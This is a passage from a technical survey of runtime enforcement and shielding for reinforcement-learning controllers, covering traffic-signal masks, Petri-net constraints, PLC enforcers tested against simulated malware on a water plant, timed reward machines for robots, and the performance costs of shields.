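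- The *minimum green* keeps a phase on long enough to be useful, for example until pedestrians have crossed.
- The *yellow* interval warns drivers that red is coming.
- The *all-red* interval stops all traffic until the cars already inside the junction have left.
- The *permitted transitions* determine which phase may follow which.

Many phases also have a maximum duration, which acts as a deadline. Traffic engineers use the speed limit, the types of road user and the layout of the junction to calculate the gap between the end of one green and the start of a conflicting one. For example, a car that enters a 30-metre junction at 10 m/s just before yellow ends needs another 3 seconds to leave it.

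Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, applied such rules to a learned controller for a junction in Lemgo, Germany. They simulated the junction with traffic measured during an afternoon rush hour. It has eight phases, and these are some of its rules:

| Change | Rule |
|---|---|
| East–west cars with pedestrians → east–west cars only | after at least 10 s |
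| East–west cars → north–south cars | only through the all-red phase |
| All-red → north–south cars, after an east–west green | after more than 6 s |

### A mask on phase changes

Müller and Sabatelli represent the phases as nodes of a graph and the permitted changes as edges, including an edge from each phase to itself. A function f(e, H, D) is 1 if the controller may take edge e now and 0 otherwise, where H lists the phases so far and D their durations. Once a phase has reached its maximum duration, the edge to itself becomes 0 and the controller has to leave. The *mask* then has one entry for each phase pᵢ:

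mᵢ = 1 if f((p, pᵢ), H, D) = 1 for some phase p, and mᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Before the neural network selects a phase, the program sets the probability of every phase with mᵢ = 0 to zero, which makes the mask a pre-shield.

The team compared the mask with a safety layer, which works like a post-shield. If the controller selects a forbidden phase, the layer keeps the current phase or, if that phase has reached its maximum duration, moves to the next one. They trained five controllers with each method. Two with the safety layer got stuck with a poor policy, while none of the masked ones did. The masked controllers also learned faster, and three of them reached a given level of reward in about 2.4 million steps, compared with 4.3 million for the safety layer.

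The table shows averages for the three best controllers of each kind.

| | Safety layer | Mask | Mask with comfort rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait of a vehicle at red | 62.2 s | 53.3 s | 58.4 s |
| Longest wait of a pedestrian | 14.1 s | 18.7 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to cross the junction by car | 53.1 s | 50.5 s | 51.4 s |

These averages exclude the two failed controllers, so they understate the mask's advantage. However, pedestrians waited longer with the mask, because the masked controllers learned to favour cars, which earned more reward, and no timing rule prevented this.

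The comfort rules in the last column deal with behaviour that is safe but irritating. Controllers sometimes ended the east–west green, then gave it again when new cars arrived during the all-red phase. A second mask prevents this, and a phase is available only if both masks allow it. With the extra restriction, cars lost some of the time that the first mask had saved them.

### When looking one step ahead is enough

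The mask checks only whether the next change is allowed now, whereas the shields for the valve and the water tank required solving a game. Let S be the set of states in which no rule has been broken. If every state in S has a command that keeps the run in S whatever the environment does, then

S ⊆ CPre(S),

and the backward calculation removes nothing. The winning region is S itself, so checking one step ahead is enough.

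The Lemgo rules concern only the lights, so traffic can't violate them. The designer only has to rule out dead ends, in which the controller may neither stay in a phase nor leave it. For example, if the all-red phase had a maximum of 5 seconds, the controller would have to leave it before north–south green was allowed after an east–west green, and the comfort rules would forbid going back. Combining two masks can create a dead end even if neither mask has one alone. With eight phases, software can easily search for dead ends in advance.

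A one-step mask is no longer enough when the environment can start a deadline. For example, a tram might need a clear junction 20 seconds after a sensor detects it. The pedestrian phase lasts at least 10 seconds and the all-red phase after it lasts 6, so the pedestrian phase can start no later than 4 seconds after the detection. A one-step mask would still allow it to start at 5 seconds, because no rule has been broken at that moment. This is the same problem as with R1 and R2 in the valve example, and the mask needs the winning region to solve it.

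### A Petri net for conflicting greens

Companies often already have a formal description of their processes, which an enforcer can use directly. *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Sachweh, Haritz and Liebig, 2024) does this with Petri nets. A Petri net has *places*, which hold tokens, and *transitions*. A transition can fire only if each of its input places holds enough tokens. When it fires, it removes those tokens and adds new ones to its output places.

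In one model of a four-way junction, each of four pairs of lanes has a place for red and a place for green. A shared place, called Safe, ensures that only one pair is green at a time. Turning a pair green takes the token from Safe, and turning it red puts the token back, so no other pair can turn green in between.

The team trained two kinds of controller. The first could choose any command, and a wrapper replaced forbidden ones with "do nothing". The second chose only from the commands that the net permitted, and it also used the net in its learning rule:

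Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′)), with the maximum over permitted a′ only.

Q(s, a) estimates the return after command a in state s, r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. Without the restriction, the controller could rate a state highly because of a command it can never carry out.

| Controller | Chosen commands that broke a rule | Average wait (time steps) |
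|---|---|---|
| Free choice, with wrapper (two best) | 35.5% and 39.1% | 7.2 and 7.6 |
| Choice from the net (two best) | 0% and 0% | 6.6 and 6.9 |
| Fixed sequences | 0% and 0% | 17.2 and 24.5 |

After 15 million training steps, the controllers that could choose freely still picked a forbidden command more than a third of the time. Their reward didn't penalize this, and the wrapper made the errors harmless, so training did little to teach them the rules. The wrapper was active in every run, so the experiment doesn't show how the junction would have performed without constraints. The fixed sequences were also weak baselines, because they held each green for only one or two steps.

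The net enforces an order but no durations, so one pair may turn red at one step and a conflicting pair green at the next, with no all-red interval between them. Sachweh and colleagues suggest extending the method to timed Petri nets, which could express such intervals.

### A shield that balances queues

A shield can also improve a controller's performance instead of enforcing a rule. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, built one that overrides a signal controller when the queues become too uneven. With n, s, e and w cars waiting on the four roads, it pays a cost of

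|max(n, s) − max(e, w)|

at each step, plus a fixed cost whenever it changes the controller's command. It minimises the weighted average of the two costs over the long run, so it overrides the controller only when the expected benefit is large enough.

The shield uses its observations to estimate how the queues grow and shrink, giving older observations less weight. Software computes a new shield every 500 seconds. In one simulation, the controller changed phases every 20 seconds regardless of traffic. When the share of cars arriving on one road rose to 65%, the shields cut total waiting time by orders of magnitude compared with the controller alone. They had a similar effect at six junctions in a model of Helsinki after a blocked highway sent cars through side streets.

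An earlier method treated the controller as an adversary and took 632 seconds to compute a shield for queues of up to nine cars. Pranger and colleagues instead estimate the probabilities of the controller's commands, which reduces the time to 0.16 seconds. But the shield's performance then depends on those estimates, and it optimises an average without ruling anything out. Its model also omits minimum green times and all-red intervals, so the shield could itself command a phase change too early. A timing enforcer would have to be placed after the shield to check its commands too. Pranger and colleagues left tests on deep reinforcement learning controllers to future work.

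### Safety rules as part of training

*SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) mostly builds safety into training. It starts from official US guidelines on left turns, one of which classifies a left turn across oncoming traffic as unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of that traffic is above 45 mph. One version enforces such rules by filtering the chosen command and turning the left-turn signal red if necessary. Others penalise unsafe choices in the reward or in the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

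To get enough collisions for a comparison, the team made simulated drivers more likely to ignore cars already in the junction. The results below are averages over 10 runs at an artificial junction.

| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no safety rules (different algorithm) | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| Fixed timing | 27.38 | 7.0 |
| Learned, rules in the loss function | 13.07 | 3.8 |
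| Learned, command filter | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| Learned, rules in the reward | 16.60 | 0.0 |

The controller that had learned only to keep traffic moving caused over three times as many collisions as fixed timing. Adding the rules to the reward eliminated collisions in these runs, but a training penalty cannot guarantee that none will occur. By the formula of Christensen and colleagues, even a controller that causes a collision in one run out of four has about a 6% chance of completing ten runs without one.

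The filter guarantees that the lights follow the left-turn rules. Some collisions still occurred, although Du and colleagues had expected this guarantee to prevent them all. In one case, a car turned left on green while an oncoming car entered on yellow. In another, a car that had entered on yellow was still in the junction when its light turned red. The filter had no rules for yellow and all-red intervals, which the team left to future work. These collisions were therefore timing failures of the kind that the clearance rules at Lemgo are meant to prevent.

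### From simulation to the street

All four traffic studies took place in simulation. In 2022, Müller and Sabatelli wrote that nobody had yet deployed a signal controller trained by reinforcement learning, and they planned to install theirs at the Lemgo junction. It is unclear whether they have done so, or whether such a controller controls signals on any public street in 2026.

Their design for the street connects cameras or radar to the network, which chooses among the phases that the mask allows. Separate software then translates the phase into light colours. The design omits the safety layer, which they consider unnecessary because the mask permits only safe phases. Keeping the layer would still help if the mask contained a programming error. The layer could also end a green at its maximum duration if the network crashed, which a mask can't do. Signal cabinets in the United States already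 contain an independent conflict monitor, which switches the junction to flashing lights if it detects conflicting greens, regardless of which program chose the phases.

### The scan cycle of an industrial controller

In factories, power stations and waterworks, *programmable logic controllers* (PLCs) operate the pumps, valves and motors. A PLC repeats a *scan cycle* in which it reads the sensors, runs its program and sends commands to the machines. If a cycle takes longer than a set limit, the PLC stops and reports an error.

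An attacker with network or USB access can often change a PLC's program. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) therefore places an enforcer between each PLC and the plant. The enforcer runs on a separate device with no internet or USB connection.

They write requirements as patterns of events, such as sensor readings, commands, messages between PLCs and the end of a cycle. Time limits are numbers of scan cycles. The patterns include:

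- *Conditional bounded eventually*: if A occurs, B must occur between cycles m and n.
- *Conditional bounded persistency*: if A occurs, B must occur in every cycle from m to n.
- *Conditional bounded absence*: if A occurs, B must not occur in any cycle from m to n.

Cycle 1 is the cycle in which A occurs. With cycles of 1 millisecond, R1 becomes a bounded absence, meaning that once *open* occurs, *close* must not occur in cycles 1 to 3,000. Each pattern covers a limited number of complete cycles and then starts again. Designers can require several patterns at once.

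Software turns the requirement into an edit automaton with finitely many states, which works as follows in each cycle:

1. The enforcer forwards the sensor readings to the PLC.
2. It passes the PLC's commands that fit the requirement and suppresses the others.
3. If the PLC signals the end of its cycle while the requirement still calls for a command, the enforcer inserts one. If several would do, it follows a fixed order of priority.
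4. It lets the cycle end once the requirement allows this.

The enforcer doesn't store commands for later cycles, so it avoids the stale commands that delaying enforcers produce.

Lanotte and colleagues prove that the output always follows the requirement, and that a correct run passes unchanged if the requirement is deterministic. They also prove that every cycle ends after finitely many actions and that the enforcer never blocks the PLC, provided the requirement allows for the PLC's waiting time at the start of each cycle. The results still hold when several PLCs with enforcers exchange messages.

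### Five attacks on a water plant

The team tested the enforcers on a simulated water treatment plant with three tanks. Two pumps filled the first tank, a valve let water flow from there through a filter into the second, and a third pump returned water from the third tank to the filter. Each tank had its own PLC, running on a small Raspberry Pi computer, and each PLC had its own enforcer.

In the first attack, malware in the first PLC dropped every command to close the valve. That PLC was required only to keep both pumps off for a time when the first tank is full. The enforcer met this requirement, as its soundness proof guaranteed, but the requirement did not cover closing the valve. The second tank overflowed, even though its PLC kept sending requests to close the valve. The team then added a rule that the first PLC must close the valve in the same cycle in which it receives such a request.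 With this rule, the enforcer inserted the missing commands and the tank no longer overflowed.

The second attack subtracted 30 from the water level value inside the second PLC, which then stopped sending requests to close the valve. The enforcer receives the true reading from the sensor, so it could send the request itself. An attack on the sensor would have given the enforcer a false reading too, but the team assumed that this would not happen.

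Two more attacks opened and closed the valve rapidly to wear it out. To prevent this, the team required that *open* and *close* never both occur within 10,000 cycles, or 10 seconds. This rule stopped the rapid switching in the tests, but it is weaker than the bounded absence given above for R1 because its formal definition applies separately to each consecutive block of 10,000 cycles. The valve may still open in the last cycle of one block and close in the first cycle of the next, a millisecond later.

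The fifth attack ran the third pump while its tank was empty, and the enforcer suppressed the commands.

### What counting cycles costs in hardware

The enforcers ran on *FPGAs*, chips whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. The enforcers worked at 1 MHz, while the PLCs ran at 100 to 1,000 cycles a second, so they added negligible delay. A requirement covering 1,000 cycles used about 5% of the chip's resources, and one covering 10,000 used 13%.

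Like a tick-based shield, the enforcer needs separate states for every cycle in a time limit. If its use of the chip keeps growing at the same rate, enforcing a 10-minute rest between chemical batches would take more than five times the chip's capacity with 1-millisecond cycles, and a little over half the capacity with 10-millisecond cycles.

Combining requirements also makes the enforcer take longer to build. For a requirement of size m with k "and" operators, the build time grows in proportion to m^(k+1).

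### From malware to neural networks

The PLC programs in these tests were not learned, but the guarantee about the command sequence also applies to a neural network that uses the listed commands. The enforcer treats the PLC as a black box, and its soundness proof covers any program with those commands, even one written by an attacker.

Some of the assumptions need a new justification, though. Lanotte and colleagues assume that the PLC finishes each cycle in less than half the maximum time, which leaves the enforcer time to insert commands. They argue that malware would keep to the limit, because an attacker who wants to control the plant gains nothing from shutting the PLC down. That argument doesn't apply to a neural network, which may take too long. The fast FPGAs make the factor of one half less important, but a network that never finishes its cycle still needs a temporal enforcer and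 a safe fallback.

The list of commands must also be finite. It can include opening a valve, but a pump speed between 0 and 100% must first be divided into steps. Even then, the enforcer simply uses a fixed priority to choose a command that the requirement permits. This is reasonable for a hijacked PLC, since its other commands aren't trusted either. But a learned controller may have made a single mistake in an otherwise good plan, and the replacement command could disrupt the rest of it.

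The physical guarantee depends on the cycle limits, which engineers derive from how fast the tanks fill and empty. These rates don't depend on the controller, but a learned controller may put the plant in situations that the old program avoided, such as two tanks nearly full at once. Engineers would need to check that the requirement still covers these situations. Lanotte and colleagues also warn that sensor noise and uncertainty about the plant could make their enforcers change commands that were already right.

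Their earlier method is much less suited to learned controllers. In *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs (full version)*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2020) build the enforcer from the PLC's own uncorrupted program instead of a separate requirement, so the PLC with its enforcer behaves exactly like the original program, whatever the malware does. A learned controller has no program known to be correct. An enforcer built from the network would reproduce the network's mistakes, and one built from the old PLC program would force the network to imitate that program, so there would be no reason to train it.

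So far there is little evidence on timing requirements for learned controllers in power, water or rail systems. The closest examples from 2025 are a mine pump that Georgescu and colleagues ran in simulation and a train studied by Feng, Zhu and colleagues, in which a shield limits the train's motion. Neither shows how a learned controller performs on a working plant or railway when an enforcer overrides it for weeks at a time.

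## Training a robot towards a requirement and holding it to one

A robotics paper's claim that a learned controller satisfies a timed requirement can mean several things. Training may have made violations rare. Software may steer the robot while it runs by choosing among the movements the controller proposes. Or an enforcer may block and replace commands to prevent violations. Only an enforcer can rule violations out, and only if the commands it can issue are enough to prevent them.

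### Training with a clock in the state

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, train simulated robots to reach places within time windows. They write each task in metric interval temporal logic, which adds time bounds to the operators of LTL, and translate it into a timed automaton. They then combine the automaton with a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and command. Each training step works as follows:

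1. The robot is in grid cell s, the automaton in location q, and the clock reads x.
2. The robot picks a command and moves to a new cell, not always the intended one.
3. The label of the new cell and the clock determine the automaton's next location.
4. The robot earns 100 points if that location is accepting. If it arrives too early or too late, the automaton enters a trap location, where the robot can't earn anything more.

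The robot learns from the combined state (s, q, x), so it can distinguish a cell reached at step 4 from the same cell reached at step 6. Wang and colleagues leave x out of their formal definition but include it in their explanation.

| Task | Time windows | What the robot observes | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | a in steps 5–10, b in steps 15–20 | its exact cell | windows met, no rate given |
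| 10 × 10 grid | a in steps 10–15, b in steps 25–30 | the right cell 90% of the time | about 90% |
| Office | printer from step 5, office from step 10 | nearby walls, doors and windows | task completed, no rate given |

The office task has minimum times but no deadlines. Its automaton has a single clock for the whole task, so all the windows are measured from the start of the run. R1 would not fit this scheme because its three seconds restart at every opening.

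Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *About Time*, allow several clocks with resets. Their *timed reward machine* is a timed automaton whose transitions give rewards and whose locations can charge for waiting. The robot chooses a delay d together with each action a, and the action itself takes one time unit. If u is the machine's location and v its clock values, the learning rule is

Q((s, u, v), (d, a)) ← (1 − α) Q((s, u, v), (d, a)) + α (R + γ^(d+1) max Q((s′, u′, v′), (d′, a′))).

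The exponent d + 1 makes rewards after a long wait count for less. In one of Roy and colleagues' tasks, a simulated taxi must pick up a passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15 and drop the passenger off within 15 more. The taxi did not reliably learn the task when the only reward came at the end, but it learned to complete all three stages when each one earned an additional reward. The team reports rewards and the number of time limits met rather than success rates.

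Tracking deadlines that can start many times takes more memory. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) start a new timer whenever a time limit begins, and include up to 50 timers in the state. They tested this on five simulated machines, including a cart with a pole and several robot arms. Each had to visit a region on the right and then one on the left, return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit, and never leave a safe range. The trained policies satisfied the whole requirement in all or nearly all test episodes. Policies that received past observations instead of timers did much worse once the 30-step limit applied.

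### Why a success rate is not a guarantee

Wang and colleagues write that all runs of their best policy satisfy the time limits "by construction", yet their robot fails in about one run out of ten. The automaton detects a late arrival and withholds the reward, but doesn't remove the commands that lead to one.

More training can't remove all of these failures. In the 5 × 5 grid, each move goes sideways with probability 0.2, so an unlucky series of moves can make any policy late, and an enforcer couldn't guarantee otherwise. It could prevent early arrival, because the command to stay in place always works. Until the window opens at step 5, the enforcer could replace every move that might end in cell a, even by slipping sideways, with *stay*.

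Even a perfect test result has limits. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy whose expected return is exactly 1, the maximum, satisfies the requirement with probability 1. Their machine pays up to r per step and discounts later rewards by 1 − r, so a run without any loss earns

r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + … = 1.

But engineers can only estimate the expected return from tests, and the team's 100 episodes per evaluation are too few to reveal rare failures.

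The reward can also favour a violation. If the taxi earns 10 points for picking up its passenger on time and 12 for driving slowly, and can't do both, the best policy arrives late. Roy and colleagues prove that their method for whole-number clocks converges to a policy with the highest expected reward, which in this case misses the deadline.

Separating safety from the reward helps, but a limit on an average still allows individual violations. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) train robots to visit goals in order, without deadlines, while avoiding unsafe regions. Their method requires the expected value of each run's smallest safety margin to stay above a limit, usually zero. If nine runs have a smallest margin of +0.2 and one has −1, the average is +0.08, which meets the requirement even though one run was unsafe. Manganaris and colleagues acknowledge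 that shields can enforce safety more robustly, but note that shields typically need a model of the environment.

Training scales better partly because it visits only a small fraction of the possible states. In one taxi task, the combined state space had about 23 million states, and training visited 2,990 of them. Many of the others can't be reached, but training doesn't establish which ones. A shield's designer has to work out which states are reachable before the robot starts.

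### Steering a robot through an automaton

Training for a particular requirement has to be repeated when the requirement changes. Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, avoid this by adding the requirement only when the robot runs. From the same demonstrations, they train a policy that proposes short action sequences and a predictor of what each sequence will lead to, such as "drawer open" or "light on". While the robot runs, their program repeats four steps:

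1. The policy proposes several action sequences, for example 32 sequences of 8 actions each.
2. For each sequence A, the predictor estimates which conditions will hold after the next change in the robot's surroundings.
3. The program converts these estimates into probabilities for the automaton's next state q′ and computes the score U(A) = Σ P(q′ | A) γ^d(q′), where d(q′) is the number of transitions from q′ to acceptance. States from which acceptance is impossible count as 0.
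4. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score, and the automaton advances according to what actually happened.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot is two transitions from acceptance. A sequence that has an 80% chance of advancing the robot one transition and otherwise has no effect scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. A sequence that has a 99% chance of advancing it and a 1% chance of permanently violating the requirement scores 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. The program therefore chooses the second sequence, which a shield would have blocked because it can cause a violation.

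With this method, a robot in a simple navigation task completed every tested sequence of up to five goals, although its policy had learned only from demonstrations with one goal each. In CALVIN, a simulated environment with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch and a button, 94.3% of runs on six kinds of combined instruction succeeded. A real robot arm, in all five trials, poured from a box alternately into a left and a right bowl for three full cycles.

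Some constraints concern how the robot moves rather than what it achieves. For these, an optional refinement predicts the robot's path with a learned model and adjusts the actions to increase the safety margin. The table shows how often the robot both completed the task and respected the constraint, in 50 runs each.

| Constraint | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a region while turning off a switch | 42% | 98% |
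| Hold the gripper at an angle while moving a door | 0% | 82% |
| Keep the gripper open while closing a drawer | 0% | 98% |

The refinement is clearly useful, but 9 of the 50 runs with the angle constraint still failed. The refinement moves the actions in a direction that should increase the predicted margin, but it doesn't guarantee that the margin becomes positive, and the prediction may be wrong.

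Zoellner and colleagues describe their method as greedy and don't guarantee that it satisfies every requirement it accepts. For example, suppose a robot has to put a block in an open drawer and close the drawer, and the formula doesn't specify an order. Closing the drawer first counts as progress, but the robot then has to reopen it to put the block in. Reopening the drawer brings the automaton no closer to acceptance, so the score doesn't reward it.

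The method does not handle deadlines. It uses ordinary LTL, which has no clocks, and its predictor estimates what will change next but not when. Two sequences that are equally likely to open the drawer get the same score even if one takes 2 seconds and the other 20.

### Runtime layers, as designed and as built

An *embodied agent* is an AI system that plans tasks and carries them out through a robot. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer between the agent's plans and the robot's skills. When the agent requests a skill, the layer checks whether that skill is permitted in the current environment, then allows the request, changes it, denies it or refers it to a person. While the skill runs, a monitor checks for violations and can stop the robot or start a recovery procedure.

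The team proves that no request reaches the robot without going through the checks. They assume, as Schneider did for his enforcers, that no other channel to the robot exists. But the checks can still give wrong answers. In simulation, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions.

The watcher detected 61.3% of violations during execution. We can learn little about real robots from this figure, because the simulation used a random draw to determine whether the watcher detected each violation, with the average probability set at 60%. No such probability is needed for a missed deadline, since a working timer always detects it. The proposal describes each skill by its preconditions, expected outcome, permissions, risk and other properties, but the description has no separate entry for a maximum duration, so a designer who wants a time limit would have to put it in another part of the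 policy.

The same group built a layer of this kind and tested it on six simulated manipulation tasks. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports several differences between the design and the system that ran.

| Part | Design | What ran |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | one module for each phase of a task | four policies, each trained on the whole task |
| Training | reinforcement learning, imitation or generated code | reinforcement learning only |
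| Safety layer | safe execution whichever skill is active | on most steps, the layer discarded the robot's entire action |

The safety layer removed 98% to 100% of violations on five tasks and 34.9% on the sixth, but the robot completed no tasks while the layer was active. The designers had placed a forbidden zone across the middle of the workspace, and the rule for this zone discarded the whole action on 75% to 100% of steps. Because they counted violations but not completed tasks, a layer that stopped the robot, much like the silent enforcer from the theory, scored almost perfectly.

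The experiment also illustrates a weakness of timers, which don't detect whether the robot has a firm grip on the object. The system switched between its four policies after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the robot was ready. In episodes where the robot reached the goal position, it still held that position at the end only 2.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a single policy with the same training budget. When the team restored a condition that let a policy finish before the next one took over, the result improved in every repetition.

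### Pick up when clear, finish within 20 seconds

For example, a robot might be allowed to start picking up an object only after its gripper is clear, and be required to lift the object within 20 seconds of starting. Here *pick* is a command, and *clear* and *lifted* are uncontrollable events.

The order is easy to enforce. The enforcer drops every *pick* that comes before *clear*, and blocks *pick* again if the gripper stops being clear. This guarantees the order for any controller, provided the sensor is correct and every command passes through the enforcer.

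The deadline is different because the enforcer can issue *pick* itself if the controller stays silent, as it issued *close* for the valve, but it can't issue *lifted*. In the game against the environment, the object may slip every time, so the enforcer has no winning strategy from any state in which the object isn't yet lifted. The requirement becomes enforceable only with assumptions about the physical world. Suppose the gripper is always clear by 10 seconds and stays clear until the robot picks, and picking never takes more than 6 seconds. The enforcer can then wait until 14 seconds to issue *pick*. If the robot's model needs time to compute the first movement, the enforcer must issue it earlier.

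| Part of the requirement | Can an enforcer guarantee it? | What the guarantee relies on |
|---|---|---|
| No *pick* before *clear* | yes | the sensor and the single command channel |
| *Pick* issued by 14 s | yes | the gripper being clear in time |
| Object lifted by 20 s | only under the assumptions | the grip, the object and the motors |
| Object lifted or robot stopped by 20 s | yes | a known maximum stopping time |

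The last row replaces the original deadline with a weaker one. If the arm needs at most 1 second to stop, the enforcer sends *stop* at 19 seconds unless the object is already lifted. The robot may fail to lift the object, but it won't still be moving after the time limit. Stopping must also be safe, so the gripper should stay closed if it is holding something.

Training and steering help with the part the enforcer can't guarantee. Suppose training has raised the chance of lifting the object within 6 seconds to 95%. If the robot starts by 8 seconds, it has time for a second attempt, which raises the chance of success to 99.75%, provided the attempts are independent. They often won't be, because an object that slipped once may be too smooth or too heavy for the gripper.

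Engineers also have to measure these chances and picking times again whenever they retrain the skill. Qin and colleagues tested an automatic gate that compares each new version of a skill with the current one before release. It rejected all 12 versions they had deliberately made worse, but also 22.5% of the sound ones. For this task, the gate would have to compare picking times as well as rewards. The order rule needs no new measurements, because the enforcer blocks an early *pick* whichever version of the skill is running.

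## What enforcement costs in performance and computation

Blocking an early *pick* keeps a robot's actions in order, but it also makes the robot wait. Enforcement has four main drawbacks: the machine may do its task less well, the enforcer may override the controller often, commands may arrive later, and computing and storing the enforcer takes time and memory. An enforcer can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

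### Measuring the four costs

*Lost reward* is the drop in average return that enforcement causes. As *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) points out, the return that matters is that of the controller and the shield together, because the machine carries out the filtered commands. Let J₀ be the average return without enforcement, J_s the return with it, and J* the highest return that any controller can earn while satisfying the requirement. Then

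J₀ − J_s = (J₀ − J*) + (J* − J_s).

The difference J₀ − J* is the performance lost to the requirement itself, which even a perfect enforcer cannot avoid. Suppose a valve controller scores 100 points an hour by violating R1, the best controller that respects R1 scores 90, and the shielded controller scores 85. Enforcement then lowers the score by 15 points, but a better shield or better training could recover only 5 of them. J* is hard to compute for a realistic machine, so experiments usually compare J_s with J₀.

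*Frequency of intervention* is the share of steps on which the shield changes the command. A high share doesn't necessarily mean a bad controller. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025), several controllers for a diabetes treatment task run behind the same shield. The part of the shield that protects a limited budget of interventions overrode the paper's controller on 13.7% of steps and two alternatives on 50.6% and 59.1%. Yet the paper's controller had the highest total intervention rate, 81.2%, because it was designed to operate close to a physiological limit, where another part of the shield repeatedly stopped it.

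The share of commands that a pre-shield allows is a more useful measure than the number of interventions, which is always zero because a pre-shield never changes a command. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reports this share for several kinds of shield.

The same paper measures average *delay per command* by timing one million shielded commands. A total of 50 seconds, for example, would mean an average of 50 microseconds per command. The cruise-control enforcer's 4.67 milliseconds is also an average.

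Fourth, computing and storing the enforcer takes time and memory. Engineers can often reduce the delay at runtime by computing more in advance.

### A platoon of cars

In an early simulation in 2020, Bloem and colleagues measured how a timed post-shield affects reward in a platoon, a line of cars that follow one another closely. The environment drives the leading car, and a learned controller drives the followers. Each car can travel at up to 20 m/s and accelerates at −2, 0 or 2 m/s² in each time unit. The environment picks the leading car's acceleration uniformly at random from these three values.

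The controller earns more reward when the total distance between the cars is shorter. It loses reward if a gap shrinks to 5 metres or less or grows beyond 200 metres. A run lasts 2,000 time units unless a gap leaves this range first, which counts as a crash in the results. The team tested controllers without a shield, with a shield only during execution, and with a shield during both training and execution.

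| Cars | Crashes without a shield | Mean run length without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward, shield in execution | Reward, shield in training and execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 1,133 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,989 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 2,000 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 1,908 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 544 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

With a shield there were no crashes, and every run lasted the full 2,000 units.

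The paper's text reports 1,000 simulations, but the caption of its results reports 10,000. Only 1,000 fits the figures. If the two-car controller had crashed in 703 of 10,000 runs, the other 9,297 would have lasted 2,000 units each, and the mean length would have been at least 1,859, but the reported mean is 1,133. The figures for 4, 8 and 10 cars rule out 10,000 in the same way. The two-car controller therefore crashed in 70% of its runs and the ten-car controller in 98%.

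The unshielded controllers had learned to take risks that looked small at each step. They crashed 703 times over about 1.13 million time units, or about once every 1,600 time units. During training, they earned much more than the shielded controllers, which Bloem and colleagues attribute to driving closer to the car ahead than the shield allows. The shield has to account for the car ahead braking from full speed to a standstill. If a time unit is one second, this takes ten braking choices in a row, which a random driver makes about once in 59,000 attempts.

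Adding the shield after training raised the reward for 2, 8 and 10 cars, but mainly because the runs no longer ended early. If the rewards are totals per run, the shield lowered the two-car controller's reward from about 0.66 to 0.46 points per time unit. With four cars, where crashes were rare, the shield reduced the reward by 36%. It prevented one crash in about 43 hours of driving, again counting a time unit as a second, which would be worth the lost reward on a real road.

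The experiment can't show how the cost depends on the number of cars. The controllers for different platoons had learned different imperfect strategies, so some of the variation between rows comes from training. The results also don't include how often the shield intervened.

### Why the least interference can cost the most

Shield designers usually aim for the least possible interference, and it is tempting to conclude that this also loses the least reward. The argument runs as follows:

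1. The controller chooses the command that is best for the reward, as far as training could find it.
2. A least-interfering shield changes a command only if passing it could lead to a violation.
3. Every sound shield has to change those commands too.
4. Therefore no sound shield loses less reward.

The premises cover when a shield intervenes but not which command it sends instead, so the conclusion doesn't follow. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) defines minimal interference by when the shield intervenes and leaves open which permitted command replaces a rejected one. Corsi and colleagues note that more than one shield can therefore be minimally intervening.

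Suppose a car is following a lorry at 15 m/s with the smallest permitted gap, and every second its controller requests a speed of 20 m/s. The reward is the distance travelled. The shield must reject the request and choose between two safe commands. *Follow* keeps the car at 15 m/s. *Change lane* slows it to 10 m/s for three seconds and then leaves it in an empty lane.

| Replacement | Distance in the first second | Distance in a minute | Interventions in a minute |
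|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 15 m | 900 m | 60 |
| Change lane | 10 m | 1,170 m | 3 |

*Follow* is closer to the controller's chosen action and scores higher in the first second, but it loses 270 metres over a minute. Choosing the smallest change at each step is therefore not enough to preserve performance over a longer run.

The better replacement here also leads to fewer interventions, so a designer might instead minimise the total number of interventions. Brorholt and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that has to stay as close as possible to the car ahead without hitting it, and compared several rules for choosing among safe replacements. Lower costs are better.

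| Rule for choosing the replacement | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Controller's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Controller trained behind the shield | 6,912 | not applicable |

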